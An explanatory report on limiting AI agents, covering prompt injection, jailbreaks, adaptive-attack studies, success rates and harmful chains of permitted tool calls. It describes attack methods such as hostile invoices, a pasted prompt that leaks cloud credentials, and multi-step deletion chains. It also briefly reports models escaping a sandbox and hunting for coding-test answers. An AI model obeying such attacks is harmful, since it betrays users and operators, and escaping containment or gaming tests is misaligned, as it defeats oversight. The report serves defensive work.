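# Limiting AI agents under adversarial prompts and chained tool calls, and stopping them automatically when they behave abnormally

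## What is an agent session, how is it attacked, and what can limit it?

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal by calling tools and reading their results. Unlike a chatbot, which answers a question and waits for the next one, an agent can search a mailbox, open files, query a company database, run code or send money, and it chooses which of these to do next. Companies use agents to write software, deal with customers and process paperwork. Much of what an agent reads while doing this work comes from strangers, some of whom write text intended to manipulate it. Developers therefore need to make certain actions impossible however the agent behaves, and to stop it quickly once it starts behaving abnormally.

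A tool call is a structured request by the model to run a function, such as reading a file or sending a payment. A session is one run of an agent on one task, together with its credentials, its tool calls and its context, which is all the text the model receives as input. The session's trace, which some researchers call a trajectory, is the ordered record of the tool calls, their arguments and their results.

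### The agent loop

Take an accounts-payable assistant, an agent that pays a company's bills. It has five tools:

- `read_email` opens a message in the accounts mailbox.
- `read_file` opens an attachment or a stored document.
- `lookup_supplier` fetches the company's own record of a supplier, including its bank account.
- `send_email` sends a message to any address.
- `pay_invoice` transfers an amount to an account.

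A clerk asks the assistant to pay this week's invoices. The session then runs as a loop:

1. The program around the model puts together the context: the developer's standing instructions, the clerk's request and a description of the five tools.
2. The model reads the context and writes either a final answer or a tool call. Here it proposes a call to `read_email`.
3. The program runs the function. The model only ever produces text; the mailbox password and the connection to the bank belong to the program.
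4. The program adds the result, in this case the text of the email, to the context.
5. The model reads the context again, new text included, and proposes its next call. This goes on until the model writes a final answer or something outside the model ends the session.

The trace for one bill is normally short. The assistant reads the email, reads the attached invoice, looks up the supplier, pays, and emails the supplier to confirm.

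A developer can intervene after the model proposes a tool call and before the program executes it. Outsiders can attack when the program adds a tool's result to the model's context. *How we contain Claude across products*, an engineering account by Anthropic, Claude's developer, describes controls at both points. In two of Anthropic's products, tool calls pass through proxies that enforce rules on files and network traffic and can inspect what a tool returns before the model sees it.

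Suppose that one of the attachments is hostile. The invoice names a real supplier and a believable amount, but it also contains an instruction to pay a fraudster's account. Human clerks have received letters like this for decades, and a careful clerk checks the new account number before paying. The model receives the invoice text in the same context as the clerk's request. If it treats that text as an instruction, it calls `pay_invoice` with the wrong account, even though every tool works as its developer intended.

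Criminals have already tried something similar. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) describes two campaigns that the security company Zscaler found on live websites. One site posed as the documentation for a programming library and instructed coding agents to buy a $3 licence key, payable to the attacker's cryptocurrency wallet. Zscaler then tested its own agent on the sites in a sandbox, using 26 different models, and the agent paid with four of them.

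### Why models confuse orders with documents

In September 2022 Riley Goodside posted examples of asking GPT-3, OpenAI's language model, to translate a sentence that contained an instruction. The model followed the instruction instead of translating it. A warning in the prompt that the text might contain such tricks did not help. A day later the software developer Simon Willison proposed the name "prompt injection" for the attack. In *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, Willison (2022) traced it to developers joining the user's text to the end of a fixed instruction and sending the model the result as one string.

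Willison took the name from SQL injection, an attack on databases. A careless program builds a database command by pasting in whatever a visitor typed, so a visitor can type a fragment of a command and the database will run it. Programmers reliably prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database never treats the text as part of the command. Willison hoped for the same separation in language models, with one parameter for instructions and another for data. One OpenAI model of the time already had separate instruction and input fields, but injections in the input field still worked. In April 2023 he added a note that a real separation looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, on the current architecture of these models.

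A language model takes in a single sequence of text. Developers now put tags around its parts to mark what comes from the developer, the user or a tool, and they train the model to give each part a different weight. But the tags are text in the same sequence, and the model weighs them along with every other clue. Research that Willison later discussed found that models identify the source of a text partly by its style. When the researchers reworded a passage to make it less typical of text under a given tag, the model classified it differently, although a human reader would hardly notice the change.

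*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) identifies the same weakness in agents that browse the web: trusted instructions and third-party data share one natural-language context, and nothing reliably keeps them separate. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned in December 2025 that prompt injection, unlike SQL injection, may never be completely fixed. Training has made models far better at ignoring planted instructions, but they still follow some.

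### Jailbreaks, direct injections and indirect injections

A jailbreak is an attempt to get around a model's safety training. It doesn't require a third party. For example, a clerk might coax the assistant into forging an invoice. Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It is direct if it arrives through the user's prompt and indirect if it arrives through content the agent reads, such as the hostile invoice.

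In practice, people use "prompt injection" and "jailbreaking" inconsistently. Willison (2024) complained that people kept saying "prompt injection" when they meant jailbreaking. He counts an attack as prompt injection only if the application joins trusted text to untrusted text, a test that maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces. Yet OWASP's and MITRE's standard catalogues of AI security risks file jailbreaking under prompt injection, as Pillar Security's *the terminology problem causing security teams real risks* points out. Google describes direct injection as a user jailbreaking a chatbot. As a result, a vendor can sell "prompt injection protection" without specifying which of these attacks it addresses.

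The early attacks were mostly direct and fairly harmless. Jonathan Cefalu of the startup Preamble privately reported the weakness to OpenAI in May 2022, some months before it became known as prompt injection. That September, a recruitment company released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to answer anyone who mentioned remote work. Willison recorded that users soon got it to post nonsense and a threat against the president. The bot could only write tweets, so an attacker could do little worse than embarrass the company.

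In February 2023, Kai Greshake and colleagues published the first thorough treatment of indirect injection, showing that hostile text in outside content could take over applications that read it. The risks grew as developers connected models to more tools. Search Engine Journal's *Prompt Injections Just Proved Something SEO Has Known For 25 Years* lists an August 2025 demonstration in which researchers used calendar invitations to make an AI system open the windows and turn on the boiler in a real apartment. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, notes that indirect injection may need no input from the user.

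Direct injection is still a threat, and the user who delivers it may be a victim. In February 2026, a researcher in an internal exercise at Anthropic sent an employee a friendly email with a prompt to paste into Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The prompt mixed routine setup steps with an instruction to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 runs. A filter on web pages or documents would have missed the instruction because it came from the user, whom the agent was supposed to obey.

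### Three sources of harm

Attackers are only one source of risk. Anthropic groups agent risks by where the harm starts, and each category has a counterpart in the accounts office.

User misuse means directing an agent to do something harmful, through malice or carelessness. For example, a clerk might tell the assistant to pay a friend, or to skip the supplier lookup because it is slow.

Model misbehaviour is harmful action that nobody asked for. Anthropic has seen Claude models escape a sandbox to finish a task, and search a project's history for the answers to a coding test. It does not expect the problem to fade as models improve. A stronger model makes fewer plain errors but is also better at finding ways round restrictions nobody thought to write down. In the accounts office, if `lookup_supplier` failed, the assistant might take an account number from a two-year-old email to finish the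 job.

External attackers work through tools, files or the network. Their methods include the hostile invoice and conventional attacks on the software that runs the agent.

The developer can add a rule that `pay_invoice` may only send money to the account in the company's own supplier record. Code outside the model enforces the rule by comparing the two account numbers before each payment. This check blocks payments to the friend, the out-of-date account and the fraudster without the developer needing to know which of the three is happening, whereas an injection filter would not stop a dishonest clerk. Anthropic similarly argues that if credentials never enter the sandbox where the agent works, nobody can extract them from it, whatever the cause.

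The rule still has gaps. A real supplier can send an inflated bill, and someone with access to the supplier records can change the account there. The assistant can still use `send_email` to pass the supplier list to a stranger, since the rule only covers payments. The rule also blocks honest payments to a supplier that has changed banks until a person updates the record. Most of the work in designing such rules is deciding on trade-offs like these.

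### Limits, containment and good behaviour

The rule on payments is a limit, a restriction on behaviour that is in force before and throughout a session, whether or not anything looks wrong. Containment pauses, restricts or ends a running session after an alarm. Suppose the assistant normally sends one confirmation per payment and now sends forty emails to an unfamiliar address within a minute. An anomaly detector, which scores how far a session departs from expected behaviour, raises an alarm, and the program withdraws the assistant's access to the mailbox. No rule prohibited the first email, so some emails were sent before the detector could identify the pattern.

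Each covers for a weakness in the other. A limit needs no alarm, but it only blocks what its author foresaw. Containment can deal with surprises, but it comes late, and ending a session does not bring back money that has already left the bank. (Anthropic uses "containment" in a wider sense, for sandboxes, virtual machines and egress controls, which restrict where a session can send data over the network. Those are limits, because they apply from the start.)

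A model's tendency to behave well is different from both. Developers can train a model to distrust instructions it finds in documents, and they can put the same advice in its standing instructions. Anthropic says such measures shape only what an agent "tends to do". A standing instruction to pay nobody outside the supplier records is one sentence in the model's context, and the invoice's false instruction is another. The model will usually give more weight to the right one. Developers can also write the restriction as a policy check, which is code outside the model that allows or refuses each tool call by fixed rules. The outcome then no longer depends on how the model weighs the two instructions.

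Training still matters because no list of rules covers everything a sensible clerk would refuse to do, and a well-behaved model will decline many bad payments that the rules miss. Anthropic relies on the model's behaviour where it cannot put firm boundaries around the agent. But even a well-behaved model will sometimes approve a bad payment, and an attacker who can send a thousand invoices needs only one to work.

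### How common are injections on the public web?

The best evidence comes from searches of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. In April 2026 Google published a study of monthly snapshots of two to three billion pages each. Google searched for stock phrases from known injections, used its Gemini model to classify whether each passage was out of place on its page, and checked the remainder by hand. It needed the extra stages because most of the first matches were harmless, typically articles about prompt injection.

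Some of the remaining passages were pranks by site owners, such as an invisible instruction telling any agent reading the site to change its conversational tone. Other site owners wanted AI systems to recommend their business, add helpful context or stay away. A small number of passages were meant to steal data, and some were meant to make an agent delete the files on its user's machine. Google judged the malicious ones crude and mostly the work of individuals running experiments or pranks. It reported 32% more detections in the malicious category in February 2026 than in November 2025, but gave no counts with that figure, so the rise could be a few pages or a great many. Two points in time are also weak evidence of a trend.

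Khodayari and colleagues searched 1.2 billion addresses from the October 2025 crawl and confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages in every million. The pages belonged to 285 of the 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites) in the sample. Site operators had placed 80.6% of the injections on their own sites. Two further sources brought the total to 15,387, about 70% of them in parts of a page that a browser does not display. Roughly 4,000 were meant to protect a site's data, 3,000 to identify AI bots and 1,500 to manipulate somebody's reputation. When the researchers had 13 models summarise affected pages, smaller models reading plain text followed the injected instructions most often, at a rate of 8%.

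A later scan by the research group Signals Corps examined over 217 million web responses and found nearly 8,000 sites sending technical headers addressed to AI systems, according to ilsoftware.it's *Un sito può dare ordini nascosti agli agenti AI*. This count is much larger than the earlier crawl's, but it does not show that injections have multiplied, because only some of the headers try to manipulate the systems that read them.

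Hostile text on the open web is therefore rare, and most of it is not written to get money. This is less reassuring for the accounts-payable assistant, because both Google and Khodayari's team started from known phrases, and an invoice that simply states a new account number contains none of them. Unlike a page found by a web crawl, an invoice also comes from somebody who chose the recipient and stands to gain. Job applications are a closer comparison, and their rate is far higher. Search Engine Journal cites a study of 196,682 résumés from May 2026 in which roughly 1% contained hidden prompt injections.

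Tools can also carry hostile instructions. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path* reports figures from the security vendor Ox Security, which examined software components between July and October 2026. Of the MCP servers (programs that offer tools to agents through a common protocol) that Ox flagged as suspicious, 22% contained prompt injections or poisoned tool descriptions. This is a share of the flagged servers, not of all MCP servers. Still, a developer who screens every email and attachment may let an attacker's text into the agent's context through its tools.

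## How well do training and filters hold up against adversarial prompts?

Developers have to assume that some hostile text will get into the model's context. They train the model to rank instructions by their source and to resist examples of attacks. They also use filters to check the text the model reads for injections and its proposed actions for danger. These defences have improved a great deal since 2025, but they still let some attacks through.

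### Ranking instructions by authority

In 2024 Wallace and colleagues proposed that a model should rank instructions by their source, which they called an instruction hierarchy. OpenAI's version now has four ranks. System messages, which come from the company that provides the model, are at the top, followed by the application developer's messages, the user's messages, and the results of tool calls.

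Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, define how the ranking settles a conflict. Let B₀ be the set of all responses the model could give. Go through the roles from the highest rank to the lowest, and let Cᵢ be the set of responses that would satisfy role i. Then:

- Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ, if at least one response is in both sets;
- Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁, otherwise.

So the model follows a lower-ranking instruction when it can do so without breaking a higher-ranking one, and otherwise ignores it.

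The ranking only helps where somebody with authority has given an instruction that the attack contradicts. Suppose the developer of the accounts-payable assistant has written that it may pay only the account in the company's supplier record. The clerk's request to pay this week's invoices is compatible with that instruction, but the hostile invoice's request for payment to a different account is not, so the model should ignore the invoice's request. Without the developer's instruction, there is no conflict, because paying the account printed on the invoice is one way to do what the clerk asked. A sensible model might still hesitate, but the ranking would give it no reason to.

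Some products need more instruction levels. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses five, adding one for user-specific configuration, so the model must correctly prioritize ten pairs of levels.

Explaining the ranking to the model in its prompt does little. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) reviews earlier work, including IHEval, a 2025 benchmark. Models performed much worse on IHEval when instructions conflicted, and stating the ranking hardly helped. Another 2025 study, *Control Illusion*, found that models respond more to social signs of authority than to the intended ranking. An invoice written in the voice of the finance director might therefore influence a model more than its rank should allow.

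### Training a model on attacks

Guo's team at OpenAI trains the ranking into the model with reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out responses and a program rewards the good ones. Each exercise has a high-ranking instruction, such as never to reveal a certain PIN, and a blank space for a lower-ranking message. It also has a short Python program that grades the answer. Training then goes as follows:

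1. A second language model, without safety training, writes a message for the blank that is meant to make the first model break its instruction.
2. It tests the message on the current version of the first model, reads the grade and revises. It has a fixed budget of tests.
3. Its final message goes into the blank. The first model answers several times, the Python program scores the answers, and the training adjusts the model towards the ones that passed.

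The attacking model never changes, but its attacks get harder as training goes on because it always practises on the latest version of its target. Guo and colleagues grade with code because a language model judge can make mistakes that the model in training learns to exploit. They keep the tasks easy so that a failure reflects bad ranking rather than the difficulty of the task. A model can score well on password exercises by refusing anything that mentions a password, so some exercises contain harmless requests that look forbidden, and refusing them counts as a failure.

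They applied this to GPT-5-Mini, a small OpenAI model. The average share of attacks it resisted across 16 tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. Against people who adapted their attacks as they went along, it rose from 63.8% to 88.2%, so almost 12% of those attacks still succeeded. The training also slightly lowered the model's win rate against an older OpenAI model in ordinary chat, from 71% to 66%, and a score for how much users like its style, from 0.46 to 0.40. The model did not get better at handling conflicts between system and developer messages.

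### Filters around the model

A classifier is a model, usually smaller than the main one, that sorts text into categories such as "harmless" and "suspicious". Developers can run one on the user's prompt, on each tool result before the main model reads it, or on the main model's output, including the tool calls it proposes. In some Anthropic products, "probes" inspect tool results for text that looks like an injected instruction, and a setting called auto mode adds a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls. Anthropic reports that auto mode catches roughly 83% of "overeager" actions by Claude Code before they run.

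Filtering tool results delays the session while the check runs. Anthropic accepts the delay because logs are little use after an attack. If a tool result containing malicious instructions leads the agent to send data out, the log records only a successful call that the agent had permission to make.

All filters trade off missed attacks against false alarms. Some injections read like ordinary office procedure, and a filter strict enough to stop them will also have a higher false-positive rate (the share of harmless text it flags). Somebody then has to check the real invoices it flags.

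### *The Attacker Moves Second*

In 2025 researchers reported attack success rates near zero for many published defences. They had mostly measured this rate, the share of attacks that reach their goal, with fixed lists of known attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) retested 12 of the defences with adaptive attacks, which an attacker revises in response to the defence. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

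Most of their attacks were automated. A program proposed candidate texts, scored them against the defended model, kept the promising ones and tried again. One version used reinforcement learning, another used an evolutionary search in which a language model rewrote the best candidates, and a third used the model's gradients. They also ran an online competition with more than 500 human participants. They did not set a small, fixed limit on attempts, because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken at all.

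| Defence | How it works | Success rate of the automated adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks trusted text with special delimiters | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| RPO | Adds a protective prompt found by optimisation | 96–98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on jailbreaks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on injections | Every case tested |
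| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on injections | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Classifiers | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Classifier | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Tests whether the text distracts a model from repeating a secret key | Every case tested |
| MELON | Runs the task again with a different request and compares the tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the method |

Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching had let through as little as 1% of the standard attacks on AgentDojo, a benchmark that measures both task completion and resistance to indirect injection in tool-using agents. The reported attack success rate for MetaSecAlign on the same benchmark had been 2%. The defences faced different tests, so the table can't be used to rank them. On a subset of the tests that both groups attempted, the automated search succeeded in 69% of cases and the human participants collectively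 succeeded in all of them.

Nasr and colleagues had seen the problem with training defences before, in image recognition. A model trained on a fixed set of attacks learns to resist those attacks and little else. In image recognition, training produced real robustness only when it generated new attacks as it went along, and then only against the kinds of attack it generated. Stacking several filters didn't solve the problem either.

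The attackers in this study had advantages that a criminal would often lack. Against the classifiers, for example, the search program received the filter's confidence score after every try, whereas a fraudster who emails an invoice normally hears nothing back. The percentages therefore show what a well-informed attacker with time and computing power can do, and would be far too high as a forecast for an ordinary day in the accounts office. Nasr and colleagues still recommend filters as one layer of defence because they take few resources to run and stop unsophisticated attacks.

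### What developers have changed since

OpenAI's training method, which Nasr also worked on, puts the attacker inside the training loop, as the image research recommended. OpenAI extended this approach in *GPT-Red* (July 2026), which describes an attacking model that improves through self-play. OpenAI uses the weaknesses this model finds to harden its models before wider release. By then, its latest models had already reached the ceiling of the commonly used robustness tests.

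Developers also combine defences more than they used to. Microsoft still uses spotlighting, but alongside a separate detection product and other controls, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*. Some developers have changed how they test. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, a report released with the model, cites *The Attacker Moves Second* as a reason not to rely on fixed lists of attacks. Anthropic has stopped reporting Gray Swan's Agent Red Teaming benchmark, on which its models had been near the maximum score for several releases.

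### Success rates in 2026

Many of the current figures come from tests by Gray Swan, a security company. It funds its public evaluations itself and decides what to publish from them, but it also does private evaluations for AI labs (Gray Swan, 2026).

Attack success rates on a retired benchmark fell quickly between Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, two releases later. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time on a single attempt, 33.6% within ten attempts and 63% within 100. For Opus 4.7, Anthropic reports roughly 0.1% on a single attempt and 5–6% after 100 adaptive attempts.

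The replacement, the Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark, has 28 scenarios in which an attack tries to cause irreversible harm, such as a fraudulent payment or the loss of data. Gray Swan built it with British and American government institutes and several model developers. Its 1,130 attacks come from a public competition, and the builders chose ones that worked on several models. Anthropic's system card gives these results:

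| Model (developer) | Broken on 1 attempt | Broken within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | – | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | – | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 3.1% | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (OpenAI) | – | 43.9% |

Anthropic tested its own models without extra safeguards but tested the others through their public services, which may include safeguards. The ranking also deserves some caution because Anthropic published it and its own model came first. The test uses a fixed set of attacks, a method that Anthropic warns about in the same document.

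In Gray Swan's own newer results, from December 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon did best, with attack success rates of 2.3% and 2.5% within 15 attacks, and Anthropic's models were close behind, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. The rate for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, whose weights anyone can download, was 94.3%. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. These numbers aren't comparable with those in the table because Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* has moved to a second version of the benchmark. The gap between the best and worst models is so large that the choice of model may matter more than any filter an operator adds later.

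The only report on OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol is second-hand. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) relays company figures of 99.99% robustness to direct injection and 97.13% to indirect injection. If these are rates per attempt, about 3 in 100 indirect attacks succeed, compared with 1 in 10,000 direct ones. The indirect figure is the relevant one for an agent that mainly reads other people's documents.

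Rates also depend on where the agent works. Anthropic tested Opus 5 in coding, computer use and browser settings against attackers that refine their attacks. The figures below are for the model with extended thinking, which lets it reason at length before it acts. The safeguards are probes for coding and computer use, and auto mode for the browser.

| Setting | Attempts per scenario | Successful attempts, model alone | Scenarios broken, model alone | Successful attempts, with safeguards | Scenarios broken, with safeguards |
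|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 0.18% | 4 of 40 |
| Computer use | 200 | 0.54% | 1 of 14 | 0.25% | 1 of 14 |
| Browser | 10 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |

The coding attacker had practised on earlier models, so that test is gentler than one in which it had trained on Opus 5 itself.

A model that resists attacks well in one setting may not do so in another. Without safeguards, attacks on Mythos 5 succeeded in 0.45% of attempts in coding but 29.7% in the browser. Filters also vary in how much they help. In the browser, auto mode cut the attack success rate against Opus 4.8 from 31.5% to 0.08%. In computer use, probes only lowered the rate against that model from 7.14% to 5.11%, and the number of scenarios the attacker broke rose from seven to eight.

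Independent tests of jailbreaks, where the user is the attacker, show a similar spread. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) describes the nonprofit's search for "universal" jailbreaks, which work on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field. The search combined publicly documented techniques into 1,500 attacks per model. It found 448 universal jailbreaks for xAI's Grok 4.5, at about $58 for a working one, and none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol after more than $14,200 of searching. FAR.AI describes its standard as a minimum because it leaves out unpublished techniques.

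### What happens over many attempts

If k attempts are independent and each has the same chance p of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. For Opus 4.7, with p = 0.1% and k = 100, that is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%, while Anthropic reports 5–6%.

Rounding could explain this gap, since a true rate of 0.055% rounds to 0.1% and gives 5.4% after 100 attempts. But rounding can't explain the results for Opus 4.5. With 4.7% per attempt, the formula gives 38% after ten attempts and over 99% after 100, whereas the benchmark results were 33.6% and 63%.

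The formula overestimates the chance of at least one success because attack success rates differ between scenarios. In Opus 5's computer-use test, the overall rate of 0.54% over 2,800 attempts is about 15 successes, all in the same scenario. The attacker succeeded about 7.5% of the time in that scenario and failed all 200 attempts in each of the other 13. If the success rate had been the same in every scenario, the attacker would have succeeded at least once in about nine of the 14. For a given average rate, the chance of at least one success in a randomly chosen scenario falls as the successes become more concentrated in a few scenarios.

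Learning has the opposite effect, because an adaptive attacker uses each failure to improve the next attempt. The hundredth try may be much better than the first. Published figures mix the two effects, and nobody can reliably calculate the 100-attempt rate from the single-attempt rate.

Success rates also depend on what is being counted. In Anthropic's coding result for Opus 5, 0.56% of attempts succeeded, but 32.5% of scenarios had at least one success. The definition of an attempt varies too. In a Gray Swan competition in November 2026, an attempt was a single message from a user, and 2.8% of 5.7 million attempts succeeded. Cisco compared single prompts with attacks spread over a conversation on 15 models, and the two methods ranked the models differently. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* reports that GPT-5.4's rate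 was 2.7% for single prompts and 24.7% for conversations, while Amazon's Nova Micro had rates of 64.9% and 30.9%. A model's settings can also matter. Grok 4.1 Fast's rate for conversations fell from 88.3% to 43.5% with reasoning switched on.

### What a low rate means across millions of sessions

If an operator runs a million sessions and 1% contain an injection, roughly the rate in the study of résumés, it faces 10,000 attacks. At Opus 5's success rate of 0.2% per attack on the Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark, 20 would succeed. At GPT-5.6 Sol's 3.1%, 310 would. If the agent instead encountered hostile text as rarely as the crawl of the public web did, on about eight pages in a million, the operator could expect no successful attacks. An operator therefore needs to know how often its agent encounters hostile text before it can use a success rate to estimate its risk. A determined attacker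 can also raise the risk by trying repeatedly. Someone who sends 1,000 different invoices, each with an independent 0.2% chance of success, has an 86% chance that at least one works.

Developers can reasonably argue that this is still a very good result. At the measured rate, the same 10,000 attacks on Opus 4.8 in the browser would have succeeded 3,150 times without safeguards. Most injections on the public web are crude, and the tests are harsher than ordinary use. Anthropic points out that its test attackers can optimise against the exact scenario and try again many times. Real attackers usually don't know how the target is set up, and each failure makes them more likely to be noticed. Even so, Anthropic says that protection at the level of the model will never be 100% effective and isn't enough on its own.

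Zero successes in a test do not establish that the true success rate is zero. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* bases its headline on 129 browser scenarios in which all 1,290 attempts failed. Even if those attempts were independent, the true rate could be as high as about 0.23%, or 23 in 10,000, at 95% confidence. That bound also covers only attacks like the ones tested, and it is plausible that new scenarios expose new weaknesses. PromptArmor, a security company, claims successful attacks on frontier models from every provider in its own benchmark of office tasks. Its *FrontierBreach* goes too far in claiming to be the only known benchmark with any success against Gemini 4 Carbon, since Gray Swan reports a 2.5% success rate.

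An outside firm tested Claude Code's auto mode on 72 scenarios, running each ten times, and reported an attack success rate of 0.00%. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes how the researcher Johann Rehberger then designed an attack for that product and succeeded in roughly 60–80% of a small number of runs.

Rehberger's result is hard to fit into the calculation with 20 successes in a million sessions, because that calculation spreads the successes evenly. Attackers look for a text that works and reuse it, rather than picking texts at random from a benchmark, and a single text on a public page or in a shared document can affect every agent that reads it. An operator may therefore see no successful attacks for months and then hundreds in a day, all from the same text. If an attack works 60% of the time on a particular agent and reaches 1,000 of its sessions,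 it takes over about 600 of them, even if other attacks rarely succeed.

The success rate also doesn't measure the size of the loss. A hijacked accounts-payable assistant can lose as much money as `pay_invoice` allows it to transfer.

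## How can a series of permitted tool calls add up to harm?

Even if the rule on payments works perfectly, the accounts-payable assistant can still open stored documents, because it has to compare invoices with contracts, and it can email any address, because suppliers write from many different ones. One of the stored documents lists every employee's salary. If the assistant opens that file and emails the contents to a stranger, the two calls together leak the salaries, even though neither call breaks a rule.

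*ChainCaps* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "permission laundering" for a series of permitted tool calls that adds up to harm. In its example, an agent reads a salary spreadsheet, fetches industry figures from the web, summarises the two together and emails the summary to a distribution list. This can happen without an attacker. A filter that checked attachments for the spreadsheet would find nothing, because the salaries are now in the text of the summary. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) also warns that a valid credential may get an agent into a system without establishing which actions it is authorised to take there.

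### Why approving each tool is not enough

A reviewer who approves the assistant's five tools one at a time makes five decisions, but those tools allow 5⁶ = 15,625 possible sequences of six calls, before counting the different files, addresses and amounts that each call could contain. The order of the calls, their arguments and their authorisation determine whether a combination of legitimate operations does harm, as *AGATE* (2026) explains, and a review of single tools covers very little of this.

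The developer also can't simply ban sequences that call `read_file` at some point before `send_email`. That would rule out 5,385 of the 15,625 sequences. It would prevent the salary leak, but it would also stop most of the assistant's work, because the assistant routinely reads an invoice and later emails the supplier to confirm payment.

The problem is common in real software. Jiang and colleagues cite a study that found 365 vulnerabilities involving several tools in 19 of the 20 agent applications it examined. The problem also affects skills, packages of instructions that developers add to an agent to extend what it can do. *Runaway Reaction* (2026) builds a benchmark from 4,000 public skills and examines two ways in which skills that look harmless alone can cause harm together. Unmodified skills can produce malicious behaviour by accident, or an attacker can adjust skills to produce it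 while each still looks harmless. A marketplace that vets skills one by one could approve every skill involved.

### The STAC study

*STAC* (Li, He and colleagues, 2025) tested how readily agents complete harmful chains when the user is the attacker. In one case, the user makes three requests that would each be reasonable alone: compress an important document to save space, then delete the original because a compressed copy exists, and finally clear out old archives. The last call destroys the only remaining copy.

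A language model planned chains of two to six tool calls in which only the final call did harm. The researchers' program ran each call in a simulated environment to confirm that it worked. The agent under test then received a conversation in which the earlier steps were already complete, and an attacking model had up to three turns to get the agent to make the final call. This produced 483 cases with 1,352 sets of interactions between user, agent and environment.

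By the third turn, the attack success rate was above 90% for seven of the eight agents, and the mean was 91.2%. Magistral-Small's rate was 77.8%, partly because it sometimes couldn't finish the task. On average, the agents recognised and refused the attack in under 2% of cases.

The chain explains only part of these results. On 390 of the cases, Li and colleagues tried a single, innocently worded request for the final step, with no earlier conversation. It succeeded 72.8% of the time, compared with 95.1% for the full chain, so the build-up added about 22 percentage points. In these tests, the attacker also knew exactly which tools and data the agent had. In a small test on real file and browser tools, where the attacker had to discover this for itself, the success rate against GPT-4.1 was 35.5%. GPT-4.1 also planned the chains, ran the attacks and judged the outcomes, and each result comes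 from a single run.

Li and colleagues tested several defences that change only the agent's standing instructions. One told the agent to weigh the harms and benefits of each tool call in light of the whole conversation. It was the most effective on the first turn, lowering the attack success rate on GPT-4.1 from 87.4% to 58.6%, but by the third turn the rate was back up to 86.7%, compared with 93.4% with no defence. Another defence, which gave the agent guidelines drawn from earlier attacks in the same environments, ended at a lower rate of 78.1%. The instruction to weigh harms and benefits was less effective on the three other models tested, where the first-turn rate stayed above 70%.

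### Have newer models been tested?

All eight models in the STAC study date from mid-2025 or earlier, and Li and colleagues leave newer reasoning agents to later work. Other researchers have tested some newer models on similar attacks:

- Jiang and colleagues ran 56 adversarial tasks three times on each of five models. Without their defence, the attack success rate per run was 67.8% for Claude Sonnet 4 but 25.2% for its successor Sonnet 4.6. It was 31.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, 53.6% for GPT-5.1 and 53.0% for Qwen 3.5.
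- *BLINDSPOT* (2026) compares five groups of attacks on tool-using agents. Attacks that combine tools had the highest failure rate for every model tested, at 28% for GPT-4o, 48% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 66% for Mistral Large 3.
- *AgentHazard* (2026) gives agents sequences of steps that look legitimate one at a time. With Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder as the model inside Claude Code, 73.63% of the attacks succeeded.

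The drop between the two Sonnet models suggests that better training helps against chains as well as single injections. But Jiang's tasks differ from STAC's and include some ordinary injections, so the figures don't show how much of the 91.2% remains. They also don't cover the models that did best against injections in 2026, such as Claude Opus 5. An agent that almost never obeys a hostile web page could still complete a harmful chain for its own user.

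### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Developers can't review 15,625 sequences, but they can check which abilities a session combines. Willison (2025) warned in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that an attacker can easily steal data from an agent that has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside world. Developers should assume that data theft is possible in any session that combines all three.

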